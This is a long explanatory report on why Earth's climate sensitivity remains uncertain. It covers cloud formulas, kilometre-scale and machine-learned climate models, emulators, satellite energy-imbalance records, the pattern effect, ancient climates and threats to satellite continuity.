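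H₀ is hard to determine because it summarises how patchy the air is, which varies from place to place. Lowering it to 75% raises the cloud cover in this box from 29% to 37% and changes how the cloud cover responds to warming. If the average humidity drops to 89% as the planet warms, cloud cover falls by 3.5 percentage points with the higher threshold and 3.1 with the lower one. Modellers can adjust other numbers until both versions reflect the right amount of sunlight today, but they still won't know which response is correct.

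In Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines*, George Matheou, a cloud physicist at the University of Connecticut, says that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover changes the warming by several degrees. The effect is large because low cloud over dark ocean reflects roughly 100 watts per square metre more sunlight than open water does, so losing it over 1% of the Earth's surface would add about 1 watt per square metre, a quarter of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

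Suppose that λ, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, would be 1.6 if low cloud did not respond to warming. The climate sensitivity would then be 4/1.6, or 2.5 °C. If each degree of warming removed low cloud from 0.3% of the Earth's surface, λ would fall to 1.3 and the sensitivity would rise to 3.1 °C. At 0.6% per degree, λ would be 1.0 and the sensitivity 4.0 °C. In that last case, the Earth would have lost low cloud from only 2.4% of its surface by the time the warming stopped, and this loss would have added 1.5 °C.

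### What a finer grid costs

Modellers could do without cloud formulas if they made the grid boxes small enough. In *Mmm-k scale climate models*, NASA climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2022) estimates that each halving of the grid spacing takes about ten times as much computing. The extra points and time steps account for an eightfold increase, and modellers usually add some vertical layers or other detail as well. Going from a standard grid to 1 km takes about six halvings, which requires about a million times as much computing. Schmidt estimates that effective computing capacity grows about tenfold per decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take six decades, so he does not expect 1 km models to be standard before about 2080.

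Even a 1 km grid is much too coarse for low clouds. Tapio Schneider, a climate scientist at the California Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine that simulating them directly would take "something like 100 billion times the compute power we have". If computing power grows tenfold per decade, that 10¹¹-fold increase will take 110 years. Schneider's estimate agrees with Schmidt's rule, by which the same increase allows eleven halvings of the grid spacing. Eleven halvings would reduce the 3 km grid of a leading model to about 1.5 m, roughly the size of the smallest clouds.

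A tenfold increase per decade is slower than the doubling of transistor counts every 18 months, which amounts to a hundredfold per decade and would shorten the waits to 30 and 55 years. But Balaji explains why climate models can no longer count on that faster rate. For decades, smaller transistors also switched faster without using more power per unit of chip area. That stopped as transistors approached a width of about 30 atoms, and newer chips mainly do more calculations at once. A climate model can spread its boxes over many processors, but it has to calculate the time steps one after another, and a finer grid needs more time steps.

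In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle together on a global grid of 1.25 km. The atmosphere advanced in 10-second steps, so a century would take about 316 million steps, compared with fewer than 2 million half-hour steps in an older model. On 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a German supercomputer, the model simulated 145.7 days per day of computing, more than five times as fast as the leading atmosphere-only models would run on a grid that fine.

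The team measured this speed over three simulated hours and planned a production run of 13 months. At that speed, simulating a century would take about 250 days on most of the machine. The 10,000 simulated years that Balaji gives for a typical set of experiments would take 69 years. Researchers can run longer simulations on somewhat coarser grids. According to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026), the European project nextGEMS simulated 30 years at 5 to 10 km.

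Schmidt's date of 2080 refers to routine use, so these results do not contradict it. Schmidt expected special efforts to reach 1 km much earlier by giving up things such as repeated runs, versions with different parameter values and simulations of past climates. Researchers use all of these to estimate how wrong a model might be.

### The case for kilometre-scale models

A kilometre-scale model is a global climate model with grid boxes about 1 to 3 km wide, though researchers often apply similar terms to grids of up to 5 km. At this size the model can calculate the rising air in a thunderstorm from the laws of motion, so modellers can drop the formula for deep convection, one of the most troublesome in conventional models. In an example from Klocke and colleagues, sunshine heats the land and sets off afternoon storms, whose rain then affects the vegetation, a chain that a coarse model has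 to represent with statistics.

Supporters also point to errors that have survived many generations of models. Conventional models tend to produce two bands of heavy tropical rain, one on each side of the equator, where observations show mainly one. Modellers have reformulated and retuned their models for years without removing the second band. Balaji cites Tim Palmer and Bjorn Stevens for the view that adjusting formulas will never correct some of these errors and that only direct simulation is likely to help. In 2022 Julia Slingo and colleagues, including Palmer and Stevens, called for an ambitious international partnership to build models capable of it. They argued that errors in simulated rainfall during El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had hardly changed in two decades. Schmidt replied that the study they cited for this had reported a marked improvement between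 generations of models.

Schmidt's main objection concerns climate sensitivity, which the 2022 proposals did not discuss. Schmidt attributes most of the differences in sensitivity among the latest conventional models to cloud microphysics, meaning how droplets and ice crystals form, grow and fall. Droplets are a small fraction of a millimetre across, so a model with 1 km boxes needs formulas for them just as a model with 100 km boxes does. The effect of aerosols on clouds poses the same problem. Schmidt also notes that sensitivity has correlated little with resolution in the past. The American model CESM2 fits the argument about microphysics, since its excessive ice-age cooling came largely from formulas for ice and other small-scale cloud processes.

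Schmidt still expects finer grids to improve simulations of regional rainfall and ocean currents. Despite the objection, they might also help with sensitivity, because air motion and droplet physics interact, and calculating the motion properly could remove part of the error. If so, kilometre-scale models should agree more closely about feedbacks than conventional models do.

### What kilometre-scale models have found so far

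Century-long runs are out of reach, so researchers raise the sea surface temperature by 4 °C everywhere, the same test the Hamburg team used to tune its model. In *Climate sensitivity and relative humidity changes in global storm-resolving model simulations*, Merlis, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran this test with X-SHiELD, a model from the GFDL laboratory in Princeton with boxes of about 3.25 km. The model has no formula for deep convection but keeps one for shallow convection, the gentler overturning of air that feeds many low clouds. The team simulated two years of the atmosphere under each of four conditions: today's climate, a warmer sea, about three times as much carbon dioxide, and both changes together.

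The team calculated a sensitivity of 2.31 °C, compared with an average of 2.4 °C for twelve conventional models in the same test. These figures are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of the full climate sensitivity, because the test warms the whole sea surface evenly.

The close agreement comes from two differences that offset each other. In the conventional models, changes in reflected sunlight add to the warming on average, while in X-SHiELD they have almost no effect. But the heat X-SHiELD radiates to space increases by only about 1.6 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, compared with about 2.1 in the conventional models.

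The comparison also uses the same forcing, 3.6 watts per square metre, for every model. When carbon dioxide is quadrupled, X-SHiELD's forcing is 9.0 watts per square metre, while the conventional models average 7.9. Halving these figures for a doubling and dividing by each λ gives about 2.9 °C for X-SHiELD and 2.6 °C for the conventional models, which reverses their order. Merlis and colleagues attribute part of X-SHiELD's larger forcing to its high clouds, whose tops are too low. The model also absorbs about 7 watts per square metre more sunlight than satellite measurements indicate, nearly twice the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Modellers would normally tune the model to remove such an error, but runs of this length took too much computing for the team to do so.

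Other models at similar resolution have produced different results. In *Radiative, Hydrologic, and Circulation Responses to Warming in Cess-Potter Simulations*, Terai, Keen and colleagues (2025) ran the warmer-sea test with SCREAM, a US Department of Energy model that also has 3.25 km grid boxes. SCREAM's large-scale response resembled that of coarser models, but its cloud feedback was among the most positive.

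Hauke Schmidt, Toda and colleagues (2026), in *More positive climate feedback with higher resolution*, tested the German model ICON at grid spacings of 20, 10 and 5 km. The feedbacks amplified warming more as the spacing shrank, and the change between 20 and 5 km was about as large as the whole spread among conventional models. At 5 km, ICON's total feedback was very close to X-SHiELD's, but again the contributions from sunlight and from heat radiation differed significantly between the two models. *ICON Simulations Suggest Model-Dependent Cloud Feedbacks in Global Storm-Resolving Models* finds that ICON's feedbacks are very consistent between two grid spacings. The two studies may disagree because they used different grids or versions of ICON. Both report that cloud responses differ considerably between kilometre-scale models.

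Gavin Schmidt's point about droplets and ice also has some direct support. At a workshop described by CMIP (2026), Masaki Satoh showed that how fast cloud particles fall can influence climate sensitivity. High clouds were especially sensitive to assumptions about this speed. When ice crystals fall more slowly, a high cloud lasts longer and keeps trapping heat. Satoh is narrowing down the right fall speeds with measurements from the EarthCARE satellite, whose radar can detect how fast the particles move.

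Researchers can reduce the computing needed to resolve low clouds by placing small, very fine cloud simulations inside the boxes of a coarser global model. *Resolving Low Cloud Feedbacks Globally with E3SM High-Res MMF* (2025) describes two such five-year runs, one with the sea 4 °C warmer. In the warmer run, low cloud shrank considerably over the regions where it forms broad sheets. Worldwide, the change in clouds' reflection of sunlight added 0.3 watts per square metre per degree of warming, which is comparable to estimates from conventional models. This is useful evidence that shrinking low cloud amplifies warming, because the model calculates much of the small-scale motion that conventional models approximate.

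So far, finer grids have mostly produced sensitivities within the existing range. Their results for clouds clearly differ from model to model, but a handful of models with runs of a few years is too small a sample to measure by how much.

### Fitting cloud formulas with machine learning

Machine learning offers a way to avoid the 110-year wait. Researchers can improve a formula by fitting it to detailed simulations of a sample of clouds, without simulating every cloud on Earth. They usually use large-eddy simulations, which calculate how turbulent air moves in a small area over a short time. These simulations also take a lot of computing, and until recently researchers had only a few dozen good ones.

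Schneider founded the Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) in 2019 to make the choice of cloud parameters less subjective, and he turned to Google for help. Sheide Chammas and collaborators at Google wrote a new large-eddy program for the company's machine-learning chips and ran it on thousands of them, producing a library of more than 8,000 simulated clouds from 500 locations in the Pacific in all four seasons. CliMA researchers trained an algorithm on the library and used the algorithm to set the parameters of their global model, which began running last winter. Schneider told Quanta Magazine that in preliminary tests the model was already more accurate than others on key measures. The goal is to make it twice as accurate as any other.

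The library replaces much guesswork with calculation, and researchers can extend it to conditions that no aircraft can sample, including warmer ones. But a formula fitted to simulated clouds also reproduces the simulations' errors. Large-eddy simulations still rely on formulas for droplets and ice, so 8,000 of them could all be wrong in the same way. To find out, researchers have to compare the simulations with observations of real clouds.

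Machine learning also helps to search the billions of possible combinations of parameters. Gregory Elsaesser and colleagues applied it to NASA's climate model, ModelE. According to their summary, which a reader quotes beneath Rasmus Benestad's *AI/ML climate magic?* (2026), they trained a fast substitute for the model's atmosphere, used it to find promising combinations, and then ran those in ModelE itself. The resulting versions match many satellite observations of clouds and radiation better, within the uncertainty of the measurements. The team also found that some parameters modellers had thought less important were crucial.

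The team ended up with several versions rather than a single best one, and which settings came out best depended heavily on the uncertainty of the observations. Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *¡AI Caramba!*, predicts that models with machine-learned parts will have smaller errors in today's climate but "pretty much the same spread in climate sensitivity", because observations of the present cannot determine how clouds will respond to warming. The climateprediction.net experiment supports this, since versions that matched today's climate about equally well had very different sensitivities. A faster search would have found more such versions.

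Reducing structural uncertainty, which is doubt about a formula's form, takes a different kind of search. Balaji describes methods that try to recover an equation from data, so that researchers can read it and check its physics. These methods had worked on textbook systems whose equations were already known to be short. They could only combine terms from a list that researchers supplied, so researchers still needed physical insight.

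In *Weather and Climate Without Fluid Mechanics*, DeWitt (2026) argues that better laws might make much of the computing unnecessary. Even a box 3 km wide and 200 m deep contains around 10¹⁸ swirls of air a millimetre across, so no foreseeable grid will resolve them all. Engineers use the laws of fluid mechanics to predict how water flows through a pipe without following each molecule, and DeWitt looks for comparable laws for clouds and turbulence. DeWitt has built a model that assembles cloudy air from statistical building blocks, and estimates that it needs up to a million times less computing than conventional simulation. The simulated clouds look realistic, although DeWitt says that parts of the model clearly need improvement. Simulating plausible clouds for today's climate is also much easier than predicting how clouds will respond to carbon dioxide. If this approach worked, though,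 a new idea would have removed an obstacle that finer grids would take many decades to overcome.

### Emulators, and climates outside the training data

A more radical approach replaces the whole atmosphere model with a neural network, called an emulator. Chris Bretherton, a cloud scientist at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worked on cloud simulations for decades before concluding that clouds might be too complex for any set of parameters and turning to emulators. In 2024 his group released ACE2, which they trained on about 50 years of atmospheric data, using simulations to fill the gaps. ACE2 takes a snapshot of the atmosphere, predicts its state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the next starting point.

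The UK's Met Office tested ACE2 on seasonal forecasts for the 23 years starting in 1993. ACE2 predicted temperature and rainfall three months ahead nearly as well as the best physics-based model. Each simulation took two minutes on one machine, while a conventional model might need hours on a supercomputing cluster.

Researchers can also train an emulator on the output of a physics-based model. Mike Pritchard of the chip company Nvidia told Quanta Magazine that such emulators run 100 to 1,000 times faster than the originals. At Schmidt's growth rate, that equals 20 to 30 years of progress in computing. If the same speed-up held for the 1.25 km model, the set of experiments that would take 69 years would take between 25 days and about eight months. Researchers could then do the repeated runs that now take too much computing with kilometre-scale models.

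The speed-up does not make the original model more accurate. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClimateBench v2.0* that such an emulator can only interpolate within its parent model's behaviour and cannot correct that model's biases.

An emulator trained on observations avoids the parent model's errors, but nothing guarantees that the patterns it learns will hold outside its training data. Weather forecasters can train a network on decades of days similar to the one they are predicting, but climate scientists want to know about a planet warmer than any that instruments have recorded. Benestad considers this mismatch perhaps the biggest problem in using machine learning to work out local climate change.

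Balaji describes a case in which researchers trained a formula on the current climate and it failed in a warmer one. They could fix it by changing the inputs from temperature to lapse rate, which is how quickly the air cools with height. In a warmer world, many temperatures fall outside the range of the training data, but most lapse rates stay within it. The fix depended on a physicist's knowledge of what stays similar as the planet warms.

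Simulations of warmer climates can widen the training data, but they do not cover every kind of change. In October 2025, Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reported on ACE2-SOM, which joins the ACE emulator to a simplified ocean. Clark and colleagues trained it on simulations of a range of climates from a 100 km physics-based model. It reproduced well-known responses to added carbon dioxide, such as land warming more than ocean. It was also more accurate than a 400 km version of the same model and used 25 times less power.

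The team then quadrupled the carbon dioxide all at once. The ocean surface warmed at a reasonable pace, but the simulated atmosphere jumped almost immediately to the state it should have reached only after the ocean had warmed. A likely explanation is that high carbon dioxide and a fully warmed atmosphere appeared together in the training data, so the network had no examples that separated their effects. The error matters because researchers often estimate climate sensitivity from how the heat balance changes after this kind of sudden increase.

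Watson-Parris and colleagues have designed tests to catch failures like this. Models must pass basic checks, such as conserving energy, and then reproduce climates that differ from today's, including the last ice age and a warm period about 127,000 years ago. For machine-learned models, researchers also train the network only on a physics-based model's simulated past and check its predictions against that model's simulated future. They can repeat this with several physics-based models whose clouds respond differently. If the network predicted all those futures correctly, that would be strong evidence that the past contains enough information to predict the response to warming, and that machine learning can extract it. Applying the method to the real planet would still require an accurate record of the real past, and the parts of that record that bear most on climate sensitivity are short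 or uncertain.

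## Observations that cannot be hurried

The records that researchers use to test climate models have four limitations. Nobody measured aerosols and clouds before industry changed them. Some changes take decades to stand out from natural variability. The oceans have so far warmed in a pattern that may not last. The evidence from ancient climates is indirect. Better analysis can reduce some of these limitations.

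### The atmosphere before industry

Researchers can estimate climate sensitivity from the warming since the 1800s by rearranging the energy balance. The planet's energy imbalance, N, is the energy it absorbs minus the energy it sheds, which equals F − λT. Solving for λ and dividing it into the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide gives

climate sensitivity = 4T/(F − N)

Suppose, in round numbers, that the planet has warmed by 1.2 °C, the forcing is 2.7 watts per square metre and the imbalance is 0.8, which gives a sensitivity of 2.5 °C. Most of the uncertainty is in the forcing, because aerosols offset an uncertain part of the forcing from greenhouse gases. If aerosols cool the planet by 0.6 watts per square metre more than assumed, the forcing drops to 2.1 and the sensitivity rises to 3.7 °C. If they cool it by 0.6 less, the sensitivity is 1.9 °C.

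Better measurements of today's air can't settle this, because forcing is a change from the preindustrial atmosphere, and Sherwood and Forest point out that there are essentially no observations of that atmosphere. This baseline matters a great deal for clouds. Added particles brighten a cloud by giving it more droplets, and the effect grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of particles, so the same addition brightens a clean cloud more than a dirty one. If the air now holds 200 particles per cubic centimetre and held 100 before industry, the brightening is proportional to ln(200/100), or 0.69. If fires had already raised the preindustrial number to 130, it is proportional to 0.43, or 38% less. Sherwood and Forest note concerns that past assessments underestimated how different preindustrial fire and smoke might have been.

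The same arithmetic shows why Sherwood and Forest expect a more accurate figure for today's imbalance to help little on its own. An error of 0.1 watts in N shifts the sensitivity in the example only within the range of 2.4 to 2.7 °C. If F has an independent error of 0.6 watts, the total error in F − N is 0.61 watts, and measuring N perfectly would reduce it only to 0.60.

### The pattern effect

The formula also assumes that λ will stay constant as the planet keeps warming. It may change, because feedbacks depend on where the ocean surface warms as well as on how much it warms, which is known as the pattern effect.

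The tropical Pacific is the clearest example. In the west, warm air rises in tall storms and carries heat high into the atmosphere, where it spreads across the tropics. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, this warm air aloft acts as a lid on the moist air near the surface. Warming in the west strengthens the lid, so low cloud in the east thickens and reflects more sunlight, while warming in the east weakens the lid and breaks up the cloud. A degree of warming in the west therefore makes the planet shed much more energy than a degree in the east.

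Since the 1800s, the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed relatively slowly. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) write in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* that feedbacks in both regions amplify warming, and that both will probably warm more than the global average in the long run.

A hypothetical planet shows how much this can matter. One half loses an extra 2.4 watts per square metre for each degree of local warming, and the other half loses an extra 0.2. If both halves warm equally, λ is 1.3 and the climate sensitivity is 3.1 °C. If instead the first half has warmed by 1.5 °C and the second by 0.5 °C for each degree of global warming so far, λ has been 1.85. A scientist who assumed λ would stay at that value would calculate a sensitivity of 2.2 °C, which would be too low even with perfect measurements of warming, forcing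 and imbalance.

Researchers once thought they could avoid this problem with an emergent constraint. Models with a high climate sensitivity tend to warm faster after the 1970s, when global aerosol forcing changed relatively little, so the observed warming rate should indicate the real sensitivity. Armour and colleagues reproduced this result with 59 models, finding that the observed warming of 0.18 °C per decade from 1981 to 2014 implied a sensitivity of 2.7 °C (5–95% range 1.5 to 3.9 °C).

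Armour and colleagues then found that the models share an error in their pattern of recent warming. In the models, that pattern looks much like the eventual one, so the λ of recent decades is a good guide to the final λ. In reality, the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean cooled over this period. When the researchers examined atmosphere models driven by the observed sea-surface temperatures, even models with a high climate sensitivity shed energy as readily as models with a low one. A highly sensitive planet could therefore have warmed at the rate we have seen, so the record of recent warming does very little to constrain the upper end of the sensitivity range.

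Nobody knows how long the pattern will last. Sherwood and Forest report that recent work points to a passing phenomenon or to effects of aerosols that models leave out, but other causes are possible and could have very different implications for climate sensitivity.

The size of the pattern effect is also in dispute. The standard way to estimate it is to run an atmosphere model with observed sea-surface temperatures and preindustrial air, then calculate λ over a moving 30-year window. In *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback*, Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues (2026) tested this method on simulated histories for which they could also calculate λ directly. They ran CESM2's atmosphere alone with sea-surface temperatures from 11 runs of the full model. The method did not recover how λ had changed, partly because it left out changes in the air's composition and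 partly because 30-year windows are noisy. In a 4,000-year simulation without forcing, λ still appeared to rise and fall, and the team could not distinguish trends shorter than about a century from noise.

This test casts doubt on the size of the corrections, perhaps including those of Armour and colleagues, who calculated λ over 34 years. But it used one model, and it doesn't refute the mechanism in the Pacific or restore the old inference from observed warming. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, researchers know less than they thought about how misleading the historical record is.

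### How many more years of data

The historical record should become more useful with time. As carbon dioxide accumulates, its warming stands out more from natural variability, and as countries clean up their air, aerosols offset less of it. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, estimated how quickly a longer record would narrow the range of climate sensitivity estimates.

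Bauer and colleagues used a simple climate model with two layers, the surface and upper ocean and the deep ocean. They chose a true climate sensitivity, ran the model from 2020 onwards with random variability, and recorded the surface temperatures and ocean heat that scientists would measure. They then treated the sensitivity as unknown and fitted the model to these records 500 times from different starting assumptions. They also treated all of the model's main parameters as uncertain, whereas earlier studies had fixed some of them, such as the heat capacity of the deep ocean.

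When the true climate sensitivity was set at 3 °C, data from 2020 to 2050 narrowed the 5–95% range of estimates by 42%. Across all the true values tested, the range in 2050 was between 40% and 109% of its original width, so in the worst case thirty years of measurements left it slightly wider. By 2100 the range had shrunk to about 1.2 °C if the true sensitivity was low. If the true sensitivity was about 5 °C, the range was still 2.9 °C wide and the central estimate was off by 16%. The IPCC's 2021 range at the same level of probability is 2 to 5 °C, which is 3 °C wide.

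High values are harder to learn because more of their warming arrives late. The surface layer responds in about 10 years and the deep ocean in about 200. If γ is the rate at which heat passes between the layers, then

slow warming / fast warming ≈ γ/λ

A high climate sensitivity means a small λ and therefore a larger share of slow warming. In the full calculation, the slow part makes up about 42% of the eventual warming when sensitivity is low and 56% when it is high. Most of the warming scientists measure this century will be the fast part.

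That is enough to learn a different quantity, the transient climate response. This is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. By 2050 its estimated range had shrunk by 56 to 67%, whatever the true value. People planning for this century will therefore get much of what they need well before climate sensitivity is known.

How quickly researchers can pin down climate sensitivity also depends on emissions. More carbon dioxide and less aerosol pollution strengthen the signal, so by this reasoning, cutting carbon dioxide emissions quickly would slow their progress. The figures above come from a middle scenario in which carbon dioxide keeps rising while aerosol emissions decline.

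Real learning will probably be slower than this. Bauer and colleagues fitted the data with the same model that had produced them, which left out structural uncertainty. They also held λ constant, and they expect that including the pattern effect would slow learning further. Their method uses the two records about as fully as statistics allows, so a better analysis of the same data would gain little, and faster progress would require other kinds of measurement.

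### What a quarter-century of satellite data shows

One record that cannot be hurried comes from NASA's CERES satellite instruments, which since 2000 have measured the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat it radiates to space. Loeb (2026), in *State of CERES*, reports that the Earth absorbed an average of 0.53 watts per square metre more than it radiated over the first ten years of the record, and 1.25 more over the latest ten. Absorbed sunlight rose by 0.89 watts per square metre per decade, and an increase in outgoing heat offset about half of that.

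*Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) showed that these two components constrain climate sensitivity better than the net imbalance does. A sensitive planet loses more reflective ice and cloud as it warms, so it absorbs more sunlight. It also gets hotter and radiates more heat. In a model with low sensitivity, both changes are small. The planet in one model might absorb 0.9 watts more sunlight per decade and radiate 0.4 watts more heat, while in another it absorbs 0.4 watts more and radiates 0.1 watts less. The imbalance grows by 0.5 watts per decade in both models, but only the first resembles the satellite record.

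The team, led by the Oslo climate research centre CICERO, compared the satellite data for 2001 to 2023 with 37 models (CICERO, 2025). All the models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C had very weak trends in both components. Models at or below 2.93 °C fell outside the range of the measurements.

Aerosols are an alternative explanation, since cleaner air also lets in more sunlight. In the models, declining aerosols add about 0.16 watts per decade. Myhre and colleagues calculated that this figure would have to be too low by at least half for a model with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C to match the satellites. They also considered the pattern effect. Models given the observed sea-surface temperatures came closer to the data, but those with low sensitivity still fell well short.

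The IPCC's likely range already starts at 2.5 °C, so the lower threshold supports that limit without narrowing the range. The higher threshold, if it holds, would cut off more than a quarter of the range. But the satellites show a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any of the models, so all the models may be missing something that could also partly explain why the low-sensitivity ones fail. Myhre, in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, adds that researchers still need to find out why several high-sensitivity models do better.

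Later studies have mostly supported this. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, examined the energy imbalance in 239 runs of 30 models. Many models gain or lose energy through numerical errors, so they first subtracted each model's imbalance in an unforced climate, which ranged from about −3 to more than 4 watts per square metre. Thirteen of the 30 models then matched the satellite average for 2001 to 2025, and those with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C did best. Most models underestimated the trend, though they were still only just within the uncertainty.

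In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used the two components to estimate the transient climate response. They obtained 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C, and concluded that natural variability had made earlier estimates based on surface warming too low.

In March 2026 about 45 specialists met at Schloss Ringberg in Germany to discuss a harder problem, which Loeb summarises. According to the energy balance,

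trend in N = trend in F − λ × (trend in T)

While the planet is warming, the imbalance should therefore grow more slowly than the forcing. With λ at 1.3 and warming of 0.18 °C per decade, the two trends should differ by about 0.23 watts per decade. But the best estimates of them are about equal. Taken literally, this would make λ very small and climate sensitivity perhaps two or three times what models project.

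Few at the meeting seem to have accepted that reading. The summary lists five possible explanations with what appears to be a tally of votes. Underestimated forcing, especially from aerosols, received 12, and an unusual pattern of sea-surface warming received eight. Inadequate theory and a higher climate sensitivity received five each. An error in the satellite trend received none, and independent ocean measurements support that trend within their uncertainty. So interpreting even a good 25-year record of the imbalance still depends on understanding aerosols and the pattern effect, much as Sherwood and Forest had argued.

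### Indirect records of ancient climates

The climates of the distant past had thousands of years to settle, so researchers studying them don't have to wait for the deep ocean to adjust. N was close to zero, which reduces the formula to 4T/F. If the last ice age was 6 °C colder and the forcing was −8 watts per square metre, the climate sensitivity is 3.0 °C. An error of 1 °C either way in the cooling would put the sensitivity between 2.5 and 3.5 °C, and an error of 1 watt per square metre either way in the forcing would put it between 2.7 and 3.4 °C.

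Researchers must infer both numbers from proxies, which are natural records such as the chemistry of plankton shells in seabed mud. The shells record conditions only where the plankton lived, so estimating a global average from these scattered values requires assumptions. Some studies, for example, have assumed that land and ocean temperatures changed equally, although land should change more. The forcing is harder still to estimate because it includes dust, smoke from burning vegetation, and the effects of ice sheets and mountains on clouds.

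Sherwood and Forest want better estimates of the forcings and temperature changes that actually occurred, in as many periods as possible. They do not think more simulations of the usual kind will help much, since a model can only respond to the forcing researchers give it. Researchers have started to use the Late Miocene, a warm period that ended about 5 million years ago, but have yet to establish how reliable it is. The pattern effect also complicates the use of ancient climates, as the ice sheets of the last ice age showed. Current models have trouble reproducing past patterns such as the temperature difference between the equator and the poles.

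### What AI could get from existing data

Scientists can still learn more from the data they already have, and AI could speed up much of that work. Sherwood and Forest see "huge potential" for machine learning to make better use of satellite data on outgoing heat, and expect it to reduce uncertainty about how clouds respond to warming and aerosols. Terra Daily reports that machine learning has already reduced errors in estimates of this heat from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator.

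Most satellite images show a cloud's top or its total thickness, but not its internal structure. Researchers can reconstruct that structure from views at several angles, much as a hospital CT scanner does, but the physics calculations are slow. In *HybridCT*, Forster, Kurowski and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to convert each view into a map of cloud thickness, then used geometry to combine nine views. They reconstructed one cloud in 3.5 seconds, with a smaller error than the standard method, which took about 30 minutes.

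The new method processed more than 6,300 clouds across a whole scene in under six hours, but its results had a correlation of only 0.40 with the clouds' true structure. The team could calculate that figure because the clouds were simulated. For real clouds, they need independent measurements to check the results. They also need nearly simultaneous views, because clouds move and change, and planned groups of satellites could provide them. Tests on simulated clouds can also help engineers decide which viewing angles to use and which instruments to launch, so AI could improve a mission's design before anything is built.

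AI could also help with older records. Measurements of ocean warming are sparse before the 2000s, when deployment of the Argo fleet of automatic floats began. Sherwood and Forest suggest that recovering old data and improving the statistics could reveal more about past warming patterns. They also propose using models that simulate the proxies themselves to resolve conflicts between records of ancient climates. Both tasks take a lot of reading, coding and checking. AI might find forgotten measurements from ships, but the record will still have gaps where nobody took any.

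Explaining the growing imbalance may be the best opportunity. Participants in the March workshop proposed a privately funded five-year study that would hire research fellows to reconcile the measurements, forcing estimates and models. They described current forcing estimates as rather ad hoc and dependent on models. Automated researchers could start this work with existing data and might finish parts of it in much less than five years.

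### What still depends on time, satellites and money

Some answers will need a longer record. If yearly fluctuations are independent, the error in a trend shrinks with the 1.5 power of the record's length, so doubling the record removes nearly two thirds of the error. The trend in the imbalance is now 0.46 watts per decade, give or take 0.16. Another 26 years of unbroken measurements would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.06.

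A break in the satellite record would be damaging because the satellites measure changes much better than absolute amounts. Bimpiri and colleagues explain that the imbalance calculated from uncorrected readings is wrong by several watts per square metre, more than the imbalance itself. Researchers correct the absolute amount with measurements of ocean heat. To track changes across satellites, they run the old and new instruments at the same time and compare them, because without that overlap a difference between instruments could be mistaken for a change in the climate.

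Six CERES instruments are in orbit on four satellites launched between 1999 and 2017. In May 2026, NASA (2026) expected the oldest satellite, Terra, to stop operating in February 2027 and the next oldest, Aqua, to last until September 2027 at most. The successor instrument, Libera, is due to launch in autumn 2027, so Terra and probably Aqua will have stopped operating before it begins taking measurements. The overlap between CERES and Libera measurements will then depend on the two younger satellites, Suomi NPP and NOAA-20.

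NOAA-20 and Libera's satellite will share an orbit but fly at different points along it, so they will never see the same place at the same moment. Loeb describes a plan to compare each of them with geostationary satellites instead. In tests with Terra and Aqua, such comparisons agreed to within a few tenths of a percent. A 0.3% error in the roughly 240 watts per square metre that the Earth radiates is about 0.7 watts per square metre, which is more than the imbalance grows in a decade. Scientists will need many comparisons to average out the random part of this error.

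According to Scientific American's *Three NASA Climate Satellites Are Dying. There's No Plan to Replace Them*, Libera's mission is expected to last about seven years, until around 2034. As of the March workshop, nobody had plans to measure the full radiation budget after that. The European and Japanese satellite EarthCARE may operate until 2034 or later, but it was built to study cloud processes, and its radiometer runs only 5 days out of every 20 to protect a rotating part.

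Funding is under pressure too. *NASA has Underspent on Research and Analysis for 15 Years* (Cartier, 2026) reports that the agency's spending on research and analysis has stayed roughly flat despite directives from Congress. In October 2026, US government auditors warned that plans for the next geostationary weather satellites could "put vital observations at risk" (Gardner, 2026, *Cuts to Satellite Program Add “Uncertainty” and “Risk,” Suggests GAO Report*). In December, *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard’s Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reported that staff losses and closures had weakened the ability of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to deliver future missions safely. AI might make up for some of the lost engineering work, but if the satellites stop before their replacements are in orbit, no later analysis can recover the missing observations.

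## How combining evidence narrowed the range in 2020

Between 2013 and 2020, the estimated range of climate sensitivity narrowed by more than half, although the historical and satellite records grew by only a few years. In 2013 the IPCC gave a probability of about 66% that the true value lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) gave a 66% probability that it lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. They narrowed the range by working out what several imperfect kinds of evidence implied together.

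Strictly, these figures describe effective climate sensitivity, which researchers extrapolate from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The eventual warming from one doubling averages about 6% more in long model runs, and the team puts it at 2.6 to 4.1 °C.

### Three lines of evidence and a prior

One line of evidence was the physics of the feedbacks. The team estimated six feedbacks separately, using satellite observations, theory and detailed simulations of clouds. Their sum put λ at 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. This evidence alone gives a sensitivity between 2.3 and 4.7 °C. The team did not simply adopt the climate models' own sensitivities, because modellers may have tuned or selected their models to match past warming.

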